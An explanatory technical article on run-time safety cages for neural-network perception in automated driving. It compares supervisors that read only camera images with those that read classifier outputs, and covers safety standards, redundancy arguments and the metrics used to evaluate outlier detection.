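# Safety Cages for Deep-Learning Perception in Automated Driving: Supervisors That See Only the Input and Supervisors That See Classifier Outputs

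## What a safety cage does in a driving pipeline

A safety cage is a run-time safeguard around a neural network, made up of a supervisor and a safe response. In automated driving, the network usually interprets camera images, locating the cars, pedestrians and lane markings that every later decision depends on. The supervisor gives each input an anomaly score, a number that rises as the input looks less like the network's training data. If the score passes a threshold, the supervisor rejects the input and the vehicle switches to a safer behaviour, such as slowing down or stopping.

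Engineers want a safety cage because they do not write the rules of a deep neural network. Training sets its parameters, sometimes hundreds of millions of them, from example images. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) point out that source-code review and exhaustive coverage testing, two staples of automotive safety work, do not apply to such a component, and that nobody could predict when it would fail. Running a check while the vehicle drives is one way to manage that risk.

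An output-based supervisor reads the network's outputs, typically its class probabilities, while an input-only supervisor reads only the image that enters the network. Which one a developer can build depends on what the perception system exposes.

### One camera frame

A forward-facing camera captures a frame and stores it digitally. The frame may be pre-processed before a network receives it, as the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes. Perception then turns the pixels into a description of the surroundings, usually with help from radar and lidar (ranging by laser). Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a manoeuvre and a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

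Companies divide the pipeline differently. Slides by Lammering and Abdulkhaleq (2016) for the supplier Continental place an environment model and data fusion on the sensing side, split planning into driving strategy, behaviour, manoeuvre and trajectory, and end with motion control. In any of these layouts, the planner works from perception's description of the scene and does not check the pixels. If perception misses a pedestrian, the planned path will not account for that pedestrian, even if the planner itself works correctly.

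Perception networks come in several types. A classifier produces one list of class scores for the whole image. An object detector produces rectangular bounding boxes, each with a position and its own class scores. A segmentation network produces class scores for every pixel, labeling one region as road and another as car, for example. Henriksson (2023) observes in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* that driving seldom calls for pure classification. However, each box or pixel can be treated as a small classification of its own, so a segmentation network performs 360,960 classifications on a frame of 752 by 480 pixels. Research on plain classifiers is therefore relevant to driving, but only loosely. Most published work on detecting unfamiliar inputs uses very small images, and Henriksson warns that the results do not carry over directly to automotive cameras.

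### Softmax, and confidence in fog

Inside a classifier, the last layer computes a raw score for each class. The softmax function rescales these scores so that they are positive and sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the raw score of class $i$ and $p_i$ its softmax output. Suppose the raw scores for some image are 4.0 for car, 2.0 for truck and 0.5 for pedestrian. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1.6, which add up to 63.6, and division gives 0.858, 0.116 and 0.026. People read this as "86% car" and call the network confident. All the word means here is that the largest of the numbers is close to one.

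Now suppose the network learned only from images of sunny highways, and the car drives into fog. Nothing in the arithmetic or the training makes the softmax output flatten towards a third for each class, though it sometimes may.

Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. If fog weakens every visual cue and all three scores drop by 3, to 1.0, −1.0 and −2.5, the output is again 0.858, 0.116 and 0.026, so it doesn't reflect the drop in overall evidence. If the unfamiliar image instead doubles the scores, to 8, 4 and 1, the output for car rises to 0.981, and the network is more confident on the unfamiliar image than on the ordinary one. The list also has no entry for "none of these", so an object of a fourth kind still receives one of the three labels.

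Training adjusts the network's parameters until its scores are right on the training images. None of those images showed fog, so training never corrected the scores for foggy images, whether they were too confident or too cautious. Those scores are a by-product of what the network learned from sunny images.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, set up this situation in Pro-SiVIC, a driving simulator. Their training images show highway driving in sunny weather. Test images from the same conditions are inliers, while images of foggy highways or city streets are outliers. Outliers are defined relative to the training set, so city streets count as outliers here even though they are common in driving. They would become inliers if a developer added city images to the training set.

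Being an outlier is also different from being misclassified. A network may correctly label a car in fog, by luck or because the fog is thin, and mislabel a car in bright sunshine.

### Rejection and fallback

A classifier with a reject option may decline to answer. Borg and colleagues trace the idea, in this setting, to the machine-learning researcher Kush Varshney, whose classifier asks a human operator to step in when its answer would be too uncertain. Contrary to the usual assumption, Varshney argues that distance from the decision boundary, where two classes score about equally, is a sign of reliability only where training examples are plentiful. Where examples are few, an input can lie far from the boundary, and so get a confident label, merely because the boundary was drawn without evidence there. A reject option that is meant to fail safely therefore has to trigger both near the boundary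 where data are dense and anywhere data are sparse. The softmax output bears mainly on the first case, and the fog example shows how little it may reveal about the second.

Rejection is useful only if something safe happens next. In today's driver-assistance systems, the fallback is the driver, who must monitor the road throughout and take over when the function reaches its limits. Henriksson, citing SAE J3016 (the standard that defines the levels of automation), explains that this duty passes to the system at high levels. The system can then no longer respond to a rejection by asking a human for help. Henriksson and colleagues instead envisage a "safe-track", separate software without machine learning that keeps the vehicle in a reduced but safe mode of operation. Engineers can review and test such software by conventional methods.

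In workshops that Borg and colleagues held with Swedish automotive experts, participants noted that needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision. So a supervisor that rejects too readily is also dangerous, and a low rejection threshold isn't enough to make a vehicle safe.

### How the idea reached perception

Control engineers had a related arrangement before anyone applied it to deep learning. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, 2023) gives Lui Sha's Simplex architecture as a well-known example, in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex one.

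The automotive term goes back to *Safe automotive software* by Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues (2011), written shortly before the safety standard ISO 26262 appeared. They worried that driver-assistance functions built on complex algorithms would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to certify, so they proposed a reference architecture with "adaptive software safety cages". As Borg and colleagues describe it, an independent mechanism monitors the sensor input and distinguishes a valid area of operation from an invalid one that can lead to hazards. When the function is about to enter the invalid area, the cage triggers an emergency stop or a graceful degradation (a step down to a simpler mode).

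Safety cages were attractive partly for economic reasons. ISO 26262 grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Heckemann and colleagues argued that a cage could meet the requirements of a high ASIL, so that developers could build the complex function it guards under ordinary quality management. This argument holds only if the cage is much simpler than that function.

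*Safety Engineering for Autonomous Vehicles* (Adler, Feth and Schneider, 2016) proposed a similar run-time monitor called a "safety supervisor". Borg and colleagues describe a four-step method that first finds the most critical combinations of behaviour and situation, such as accelerating when a slower vehicle is close ahead. Engineers then build a tailored supervisor to guard against each one.

The Swedish SMILE projects brought the cage to deep-learning perception. In the first of them, a concept study, Englund, Borg and Duran (2017), in *SMILE*, named the safety cage as one of the main results and proposed building one that monitors the input to the perception network. They kept Heckemann's two areas, but these had to be defined differently for camera images. An engineer can write down the valid range of a speed or a distance but not of images, so the cage has to rely on similarity to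 the training data, and a component that measures this similarity may itself be a neural network. Henriksson and colleagues call this a catch-22 because it is unclear what safety engineers gain if one deep network supervises another. They reply that redundancy between independently built components is a standard safety technique. I think this reply no longer relies on Heckemann's argument from simplicity.

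SMILE II, which ran from October 2017 to September 2019, produced the 2019 evaluation study and two demonstrators with camera input. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that co-funded the work, reports in its *SMILE II* summary that one demonstrator showed two different safety cages in Pro-SiVIC on a PC, with automotive hardware left for future work. A third project ran from 2020 to 2022 and built an open-source emergency-braking system called SMIRK, according to Vinnova's *SMILE III* summary. In a separate line of research, *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) narrows the "dependability cage", a monitor for a whole automated driving system, to perception.

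### Cages on control commands

"Safety cage" can also mean a device at the other end of the pipeline that limits what the vehicle does, without checking whether an input looks familiar. *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) applies this kind of cage to a network that controls throttle and brake on a simulated highway. The network receives four numbers rather than images: the time headway to the vehicle in front, the relative velocity, and the car's own velocity and acceleration. Its output $y$ runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle).

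Two cages watch the gap ahead. One uses time headway, the distance divided by the car's own speed. The other uses time-to-collision, the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Both are necessary. A car that follows 15 metres behind another, each at 30 metres per second, has no finite time-to-collision because the gap is not closing, yet its headway is half a second and a sudden stop in front would leave no time to react. When either measure signals danger, the cages set a minimum amount of braking $y_{sc}$, and the command that reaches the vehicle is

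$$y = \min(y_{nn}, y_{sc})$$

where $y_{nn}$ is the network's command. If the network calls for light throttle at 0.2 and the cages require −0.6, the car brakes at −0.6. If the network already brakes at −0.8, the cages change nothing.

Kuutti and colleagues tested a deliberately weak network, with one hidden layer of ten neurons, on lead vehicles that sometimes braked hard. The training data contained no emergency braking. Without cages, the network crashed six times in ten hours of simulated driving. In the plotted emergency manoeuvres, it began to slow down and then accelerated into the car ahead. With cages, it had no crashes in ten hours, and the cages corrected 360 commands for a total of 14.4 seconds. A larger network needed no corrections and did not crash either. The thresholds were tuned on the risk of forward collision, and the tests covered only following a car in one lane, so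 the results do not establish a general crash rate.

For perception, the limits of this design matter more than its score. The cage is transparent because anyone can check two divisions and a minimum, but it needs the distance to the car in front. The simulated system received that distance as a number, while a real vehicle has to measure it. If the measurement comes from a camera network that fails to detect a car in fog, the cage has no distance to check. A cage on perception acts earlier, on the image itself, so it addresses a failure that may otherwise carry through to a cage on commands.

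### Broken parts and insufficient functions

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed camera or a corrupted memory cell. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise because a function is insufficient even though nothing has broken. Fog on a highway falls under SOTIF because the network can miss a car even when the camera and processor work as designed. SOTIF classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe, and developers are expected to reduce both the known and the unknown unsafe scenarios. A supervisor is one possible measure against the unknown ones, because it does not need a list of the scenarios it should reject. The supervisor's own processor can also fail, and that hazard falls under ISO 26262.

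## Where the supervisor sits and what it can read

A perception network is a chain of layers. An image $x$ enters the first layer, each layer passes a list of numbers to the next, and the last one produces the output $y$, such as a list of class probabilities. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, cut this chain at one point:

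$$x \xrightarrow{\ \Phi\ } z \xrightarrow{\ \Psi\ } y$$

Here $z$ holds the values of a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), $\Phi$ is the layers up to that point, and $\Psi$ is the rest. A supervisor can read $x$, $z$ or $y$.

An input-only supervisor receives a copy of the camera image $x$ and processes it on a separate branch from the network. The two branches meet where the vehicle either uses the network's output $y$ or starts its safe response. An output-based supervisor sits after the network on the same branch. It computes a score from $y$, for instance one minus the largest softmax output, once the network has finished processing the image.

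### Hidden layers and gradients

Some supervisors read $z$. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) fit a small model to the values that the training images produce in one early layer. They argue that the last layers keep the information that separates one class from another, which may not separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Because the layer comes early, the supervisor's result could be ready before the network finishes. However, the developer needs access to the network's internal values and has to find the right layer. Abdelzad and colleagues found that the best layer changed when they trained the same architecture on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, two collections of small photographs.

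ODIN, a method by Liang, Li and Srikant, uses a softmax value as its final score, but first shifts the image slightly in the direction that raises the network's largest output. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that this shift requires the gradient, the rate at which that output changes with each pixel. A sealed unit that reports class probabilities but no gradients therefore cannot support ODIN in its standard form.

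Monte Carlo dropout raises a similar problem. It runs the network several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Schotschneider and colleagues classify it as output monitoring, which they describe as needing no access to internal layers. But Abdelzad and colleagues point out that it works only on networks trained with dropout layers, and those layers must stay active during driving. The table below therefore lists what a supervisor needs from the network as well as what it reads.

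| Supervisor reads | Earliest verdict | Access it needs at run time | Work after retraining on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Before or during the network's run | The image | None on the supervisor itself |
| Hidden layer | When that layer has finished | Internal values | Refit the supervisor, perhaps on another layer |
| Class probabilities | After the network's run | The probabilities | Check and reset the threshold |
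| Class probabilities, with gradients (ODIN) | After a further backward and forward run | The probabilities, the gradients and a way to submit an altered image | Retune the image shift and reset the threshold |

The last column assumes that the training images stay the same. If the developer adds city streets to a set of highway images, an input-only supervisor needs retraining too, or it will keep rejecting streets that the network can now handle.

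Even with the same images, "none" applies only to the supervisor. The retrained network may fail on different frames than the old one did, but each frame's anomaly score stays the same, so the developer has to test the network and supervisor together again.

### How the 2019 study defines the input-only case

Henriksson and colleagues define the input-only case as one where the supervisor can read only the data entering the perception stage of a vehicle's decision-and-control pipeline. Because the supervisor has no softmax output to read, they used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to compress and rebuild images.

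They present this as a scenario and do not say why a developer would be in it. Several explanations are possible, and some have better evidence than others.

### Bought-in perception units

A carmaker may buy its perception unit from a supplier. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, report that third parties often develop learned components, and that the companies integrating them may lack access to the training data, architecture, weights, activations and gradients. This is good evidence that these companies often cannot use hidden-layer supervisors or ODIN. It does not show that suppliers withhold class probabilities, and the paper's proposed monitor reads the component's outputs.

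For class probabilities, there is only an engineering argument. Cheng and colleagues note that post-processing an object detector's raw output removes overlapping boxes with lower scores. A supplier could deliver only the finished list of objects, each with a label and a position. The carmaker would then get no probabilities, and no entry for a pedestrian the network had missed.

Missing training data is also a problem for an input-only supervisor, which is supposed to learn what the network's training images look like. If the carmaker trains the supervisor on its own recordings, a low anomaly score means that a frame resembles those recordings. If those recordings include night driving and the supplier's training images do not, the supervisor would accept night frames that it should reject. Buying in the perception unit is therefore a weaker reason for input-only supervision than it first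 appears, unless the supplier shares its training images or at least describes them closely.

### Networks that steer

Some driving networks don't output classes. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) studies networks that learn from human drivers to turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. The best angle for a new stretch of road is generally unknown, and even if it were known, nobody could say in advance how large a deviation counts as an error. The paper's supervisor, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder on the centre camera's image and requires no change to the driving network. *DeepGuard* (2021) applies an autoencoder to a driving system that predicts steering, throttle and braking.

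These designs are input-only and were built for networks without class probabilities, so the documentary evidence is strongest here. But a supervisor for such a network can still use more than the image. Sharifi and colleagues also tested their monitor on a lane-keeping system without classes, and it forecasts safety violations from the system's recent outputs and its driving conditions. The reason for using only the input, a lack of class probabilities, also doesn't apply to a vehicle with a separate perception stage, where the networks do produce classes.

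### An earlier verdict

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) observe in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that an input-only supervisor can reject a frame before the perception network processes it. Whether this gains any time depends on the speed of both components.

Suppose the network needs 40 milliseconds per frame and an autoencoder needs 60. If they run in parallel, the autoencoder's result arrives at 60 milliseconds, whereas a softmax check would be ready just after 40. If the network runs only after the autoencoder accepts a frame, every accepted frame takes 100 milliseconds. That is the whole interval between frames at 10 frames per second, the rate Cheng and colleagues use as a realistic example.

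ODIN takes longer because it needs two forward passes and one backward pass, according to Abdelzad and colleagues, who warn that the additional time can be an issue for real-time systems. If each pass took 40 milliseconds, ODIN's result would take 120 milliseconds and arrive after the next frame.

These timings are invented, and the case for an earlier verdict remains an engineering argument. It holds when the supervisor is faster than the network, which is likely for a simple brightness check but uncertain for an autoencoder. The gain is also modest, since a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 centimetres in 20 milliseconds.

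### Independence from the supervised network

Ferreira and colleagues count independence from the monitored network as an advantage of input monitoring because it simplifies the software engineering. A separate safety team can build an external monitor later without retraining the network. Schotschneider and colleagues add that leaving the network unmodified preserves its certification. Many output-based supervisors can also be added later without retraining or loss of certification, since a threshold on class probabilities does not modify the network.

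Only the input-only supervisor produces an anomaly score that does not depend on the network's computation. If the network confidently classifies a strange image as "car", that confidence cannot lower the score.

However, the score contains no information about how this particular network fails. Ferreira and colleagues warn that two networks trained on the same images may not learn the same features, so an autoencoder may generalise differently from the network it supervises. It might reconstruct an image of a foggy road well and accept it, even though the fog causes the perception network to fail.

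Their survey concludes that input monitoring works well when developers have clearly defined the conditions in which the system should operate and the network is reliably free of errors within them. Every error then lies outside those conditions, so detecting unfamiliar images amounts to detecting errors. Being reliably error-free is a demanding requirement. The survey reports that the leading object detector on COCO, a standard image collection, has a mean average precision of around 63%, even on test images assumed to come from the same distribution as the training images.

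### ASIL decomposition

Independence also helps in a safety argument. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes how a safety goal takes on the safety integrity level (ASIL) of its hazard, and how the requirements derived from that goal inherit the same level. If engineers rate a missed vehicle as ASIL D, a perception network that must find vehicles inherits ASIL D, and nobody knows how to develop a deep network to that level by the standard's usual methods.

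ASIL decomposition can lower the level for part of a system. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split ASIL D into D and QM (ordinary quality management, with no ASIL), C and A, or B and B. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) states that the elements must be sufficiently independent and redundant, meaning that each can satisfy the original requirement alone. If they are not independent enough, both keep the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

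In the SMILE project, Englund and colleagues named this kind of decomposition as their long-term goal, with a safety cage functionally redundant to the control system. As in the proposal by Heckemann and colleagues, only the complex function would stay under quality management. The cage would be "comparably simple and deterministic", so engineers could verify it by traditional means or perhaps prove it correct.

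*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) similarly proposes pairing an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor that engineers can verify to a lower level, such as ASIL B. But an ASIL B monitor fits only the split of ASIL D into two ASIL B parts, so the AI component must still meet ASIL B requirements. The network can stay at QM only if the cage meets the full ASIL D requirements.

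A supervisor that measures familiarity has particular trouble meeting the redundancy condition. On a sunny highway exactly like the training images, the network might miss the car ahead. The supervisor would accept the frame because it is familiar, and the vehicle would drive on. The cage cannot satisfy the requirement "brake for the car ahead" on its own because it does not detect cars. It covers only failures that coincide with unfamiliar input. A cage on control commands that monitors the headway comes closer to redundancy because it can brake regardless of what the network commands, provided the measured distance is correct.

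*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by participants in the development of ISO 26262, reports that some applications of the method do not fully match the standard's intent. Decomposition addresses systematic failures, which come from design and development, and is not meant to lower hardware levels for random failures, according to the paper. However, a network's failure to detect cars in fog falls under SOTIF, so decomposition under ISO 26262 would not be enough even if both conditions held.

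### One deep network supervising another

The SMILE argument depends on a simple cage, but the 2019 study used a VAE. The catch-22 raised by Henriksson and colleagues applies here because the VAE is as hard to verify as the network it supervises. Engineers can make a trained VAE deterministic, so that the same frame always gets the same score, but they still can't review its learned parameters line by line or show that it will reject every dangerous frame. As a result, neither the VAE nor the network could carry ASIL D.

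Ferreira and colleagues describe simple supervisors that use conventional image processing to compare noise and lighting with normal patterns. One such method detects water droplets in driving images. These checks are good at finding sensor defects and changes in weather or light. They are worse at detecting new kinds of object and familiar objects with unusual attributes, where, according to the survey, autoencoders should have a better chance. The simple checks are easy to verify, while autoencoders may catch subtler changes, and nobody has yet shown how to get both advantages from the image alone.

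The reply from redundancy, that two independently built components can protect each other, survives in a weaker form. A VAE learns without class labels, so a labelling mistake that misleads the classifier does not affect it. That makes it useful as a second line of defence, even if it cannot support a lower ASIL for the network. How much it helps depends on how often both components fail on the same frame:

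$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{network fails}) \times P(\text{supervisor accepts} \mid \text{network fails})$$

Suppose the network fails on 1% of frames and the supervisor accepts 5% of the frames it should reject. If the supervisor also accepts 5% of the frames on which the network fails, both fail on 0.05% of all frames. If a shared weakness makes the supervisor accept half of the network's failures, both fail on 0.5% of all frames.

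Training the VAE and the network on the same images can be a weakness, because a handful of foggy frames might be enough for the VAE to treat fog as familiar but too few for the network to find cars in it.

### The shared camera

In a common-cause failure, one event defeats several components that were supposed to protect each other. ISO 26262 calls for an analysis of dependent failures to find such events. An input-only supervisor is separate from the perception network, but both read the same camera.

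A supervisor that reads the same camera images as the network can still catch some camera faults. Dirt on the lens, for example, can make an image look so unusual that the supervisor rejects it. The dangerous faults are those that leave the image looking normal. If the camera freezes on a frame of open highway, the supervisor keeps receiving a familiar image and the network keeps reporting an empty road. An object outside the camera's field of view doesn't appear in either component's input.

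Henriksson and colleagues reduced their simulated images from 752 by 480 pixels to 320 by 192 for the VAE. This shrinks a distant figure from 10 pixels tall to 4, so the supervisor may lose details that a full-resolution network would still receive.

An output-based supervisor also depends on the camera, as well as on the whole perception network, so moving the supervisor within the software does not remove the common cause. Using a different sensor can remove it, at least for camera faults. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives the example of a monitor that compares distances measured by lidar and by a stereo camera. Such a monitor could detect the frozen frame once the lidar picked up an approaching vehicle.

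The fallback needs the same scrutiny. ISO 26262 mostly assumes that a vehicle is safe once a faulty function is switched off. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* rejects this assumption for automated vehicles because they have to keep operating. Rejecting a blinded camera's image achieves little if the safe-track steers by the same camera.

### Unfamiliar images and uncertain answers

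In the 2017 SMILE report, Englund and colleagues wanted a cage that would monitor the input to perception to detect anomalies in the model's "classification uncertainty". A monitor that sees only the input cannot do this directly. This combines two aims, finding images unlike the training data and finding images on which the network's answer is doubtful.

Detecting unusual frames and estimating a classifier's uncertainty are different aims, because two networks can have different uncertainty about the same frame. One may give car and truck similar probabilities while the other strongly favors one class. An autoencoder that reads only the frame gives it a single anomaly score, which cannot match the uncertainty of both networks.

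As a side benefit, the report proposed collecting the images about which the perception network was least certain, to guide later training. An input-only supervisor would instead collect the least familiar images, which could include odd-looking scenes that the network handles easily and would leave out ordinary scenes that confuse it. By the time Borg and colleagues described the workshops in 2018, the cage's task was novelty detection, which means raising an alert when an input falls outside the training region.

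A supervisor can learn to connect images with a particular network's failures. Ferreira and colleagues call this introspection and cite work by Kuhn and colleagues, who trained a model on past disengagements (moments when automated driving stopped and a human took over) to predict future ones from camera images and other vehicle data. A version that read only images would count as input-only on the road. But developers would have to run the perception network, record where it failed and train the supervisor on those failures, then repeat the work whenever the network changed. The supervisor would therefore lose the independence from the network that made input-only supervision attractive.

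## Which measurements require the classifier's answers

Engineers can measure how well a supervisor separates inliers from outliers without running the perception network. They need test images labelled as inlier or outlier, and the supervisor's anomaly score for each one. To measure how many perception errors the supervisor misses, they also need the network's answer for each image and the true class. Only one of the seven measures in the 2019 framework by Henriksson and colleagues requires this additional information.

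### Measures that need only scores and labels

The framework counts an outlier as a positive. For a supervisor that rejects every input scoring above a threshold $\epsilon$, three ratios follow:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{rejected outliers}}{\text{all outliers}} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{rejected inliers}}{\text{all inliers}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{rejected outliers}}{\text{all rejected inputs}}$$

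TPR is the true positive rate, also called recall, and FPR is the false positive rate, or false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

Both areas include thresholds that no vehicle would use, so the framework also takes readings at single points. TPR05 is the TPR at the threshold where the FPR is 5%. P95 is the precision where the recall is 95%. FNR95 is the share of outliers that the supervisor still accepts when it rejects 95% of the inliers. These are the most dangerous outliers, because they look more ordinary to the supervisor than nearly all the ordinary images. (The paper asks at this point for a low anomaly score on outliers, apparently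 a slip for a high one.)

Precision depends on how common outliers are in the test set. A supervisor with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% has a precision of 95% if half the images are outliers, but below 2% if one image in a thousand is, because false alarms on inliers then far outnumber correct rejections. AUPRC and P95 from a balanced test set therefore poorly predict how often a rejection on the road would be justified.

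The sixth measure is the coverage breakpoint at full anomaly detection (CBFAD), the highest coverage at which the supervisor accepts no outliers. An engineer finds it by setting the threshold just below the lowest-scoring outlier and counting the accepted images. One outlier that scores lower than every inlier reduces CBFAD to zero, the value the study reports for its softmax supervisor.

### Risk and coverage

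Rejecting more images usually makes a system safer but less useful. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe this trade-off with two quantities. Let $g(x_i)$ be 1 if the supervisor accepts image $i$ and 0 if it rejects it. Let $\ell_i$ be 1 if the classifier's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Over $n$ test images,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i) \qquad\qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)}$$

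Coverage is the number of accepted images divided by $n$, so it doesn't involve the classifier. Risk includes $\ell_i$, and calculating $\ell_i$ requires both the classifier's answer and the true class. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. If the supervisor tends to reject wrong answers first, risk falls as coverage shrinks.

The 2019 framework counts every answer on an outlier as an error, which lowers the measured accuracy. The study's classifier labels 91.9% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Adding 10,000 outliers leaves 9,190 right answers among 20,000 images, so accuracy falls to 46%. The seventh measure, the coverage breakpoint at performance level (CBPL), is the highest coverage at which the supervisor restores the original accuracy. With only 9,190 right answers, the supervisor can accept at most 10,000 images and still reach 91.9%.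 CBPL therefore cannot exceed the share of inliers in the test set, which is 50% here.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) point out in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* that a drawback of CBPL is that more accurate classifiers need stricter supervisors. If a supervisor accepts all 10,000 inliers and 500 outliers, a classifier that is 95% accurate on inliers drops to 90.5% and must recover 4.5 points, while one that is 80% accurate drops to 76.2% and must recover only 3.8. They therefore add Cov10, the coverage at a fixed error rate of 10%, which also requires the classifier's answers.

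The same paper reports CBPL values of up to 52.9% with equal numbers of inliers and outliers. It attributes values above 50% to the supervisor also rejecting inliers that the classifier would have got wrong. But such rejections cannot raise CBPL above 50% if every outlier counts as an error, so the calculation probably counted some of the classifier's answers on outliers as correct.

| Measure | Definition | Data needed |
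|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Area under the curve of TPR against FPR | Scores, inlier/outlier labels |
| AUPRC | Area under the curve of precision against recall | Scores, inlier/outlier labels |
| TPR05 | TPR at 5% FPR | Scores, inlier/outlier labels |
| P95 | Precision at 95% recall | Scores, inlier/outlier labels |
| FNR95 | Share of outliers accepted at 95% FPR | Scores, inlier/outlier labels |
| CBFAD | Highest coverage with no outlier accepted | Scores, inlier/outlier labels |
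| CBPL | Highest coverage at the original accuracy | The same, plus the classifier's answers and the true classes |
| Risk-coverage curve | Error rate among accepted images at each coverage | The same, plus the classifier's answers and the true classes |

### Why the VAE has a CBFAD value

Henriksson and colleagues had no classifier output for the VAE, so they could not measure the supervisor's effect on accuracy. They concluded that they did not need to consider the measures related to risk and coverage. However, their results table marks only CBPL as not applicable to the VAE. It lists the VAE's CBFAD as 0.5 with foggy highways as outliers and 0.62 with city streets.

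The table is consistent with the definitions, because CBFAD requires only scores and labels. The VAE separated inliers from outliers perfectly in both tests, so its CBFAD is simply the share of inliers. The study lists 788 inlier test images, 787 foggy images and 488 city images, and

$$\frac{788}{788+787} = 0.50 \qquad\qquad \frac{788}{788+488} = 0.62$$

The higher figure for city streets reflects the smaller number of city images and does not mean that the VAE handled them better.

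The authors could even have filled in CBPL. When AUROC is 1, some threshold accepts every inlier and no outliers. Accuracy at that threshold equals the original accuracy, and accepting one more outlier would lower it because every outlier counts as an error. CBPL therefore equals the share of inliers for any classifier that gets at least one inlier right. The authors could not know the original accuracy or the risk at any lower coverage.

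### Eight images and two classifiers

Input-only scores determine AUROC but not which inputs a classifier gets wrong, as a small example shows. Six inliers, A to F, have input-only scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and two outliers score 0.8 and 0.9. Every outlier scores higher than every inlier, so AUROC is 1. Among the inliers, classifier 1 gets only F wrong and classifier 2 gets only A wrong. Each classifier's answers on the two outliers also count as errors.

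| Accepted images | Coverage | Risk, classifier 1 | Risk, classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| A to B | 2/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A to C | 3/8 | 0 | 1/3 |
| A to D | 4/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| A to E | 5/8 | 0 | 1/5 |
| A to F | 6/8 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A to F and one outlier | 7/8 | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| All | 8/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

With a threshold of 0.55, the supervisor accepts A to E. Coverage is 5/8 for both classifiers, but risk is 0 for classifier 1 and 1/5 for classifier 2. A threshold of 0.7 accepts all six inliers. Lowering it to 0.55 rejects the only inlier that classifier 1 gets wrong, but classifier 2 gets that inlier right, so its risk rises from 1/6 to 1/5. An engineer who has only the scores cannot tell whether the stricter threshold will lower the risk or raise it.

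Only the risk-coverage curve distinguishes the two classifiers; none of the seven measures does, including CBPL, which is 6/8 for both. AUROC also does not measure the gap between inlier and outlier scores. It would still be 1 if the outliers scored 0.61 and 0.62, although a slight change in the camera image might then push one below the threshold.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a test of misclassification detection depends on the classifier, while a test of outlier detection does not. They simulated a perfect outlier detector by using the known inlier and outlier labels as its output, then counted how many classifier errors it caught. In 18 tests, the outliers belonged to classes the network had never learned, so it could not classify them correctly. The detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, because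 the network also misclassified some inliers, which the detector accepted.

The same paper describes outliers that the classifier labels correctly. A network with 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 still labelled 80.4% of the images correctly after the researchers doubled the brightness, and 55.2% after they tripled it. Counting every outlier as an error would therefore overstate the risk. In the eight-image example, if classifier 1 is right about both outliers, accepting all eight images gives a risk of 1/8, and rejecting the outliers raises it to 1/6.

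This matters for driving because the foggy images in the 2019 study were the inlier test images with fog added. Any car in them still belongs to a known class, and a perception network might still detect it. Treating every outlier as an error therefore makes more sense for objects of an unknown class than for weather.

### Access on the road and on the test bench

An input-only supervisor reads only the image during driving, but in evaluation engineers can run it and the perception network on the same recorded images and log the anomaly score, the network's answer and the true class for every frame. From this log they can draw the same kind of risk-coverage curve as for a softmax supervisor. Guérin and colleagues call this easy wherever researchers have labelled data and can run the network. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical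 Machine Learning* that methods for detecting outliers and methods for detecting model errors often overlap, and differ mainly in their objective and in how researchers evaluate them.

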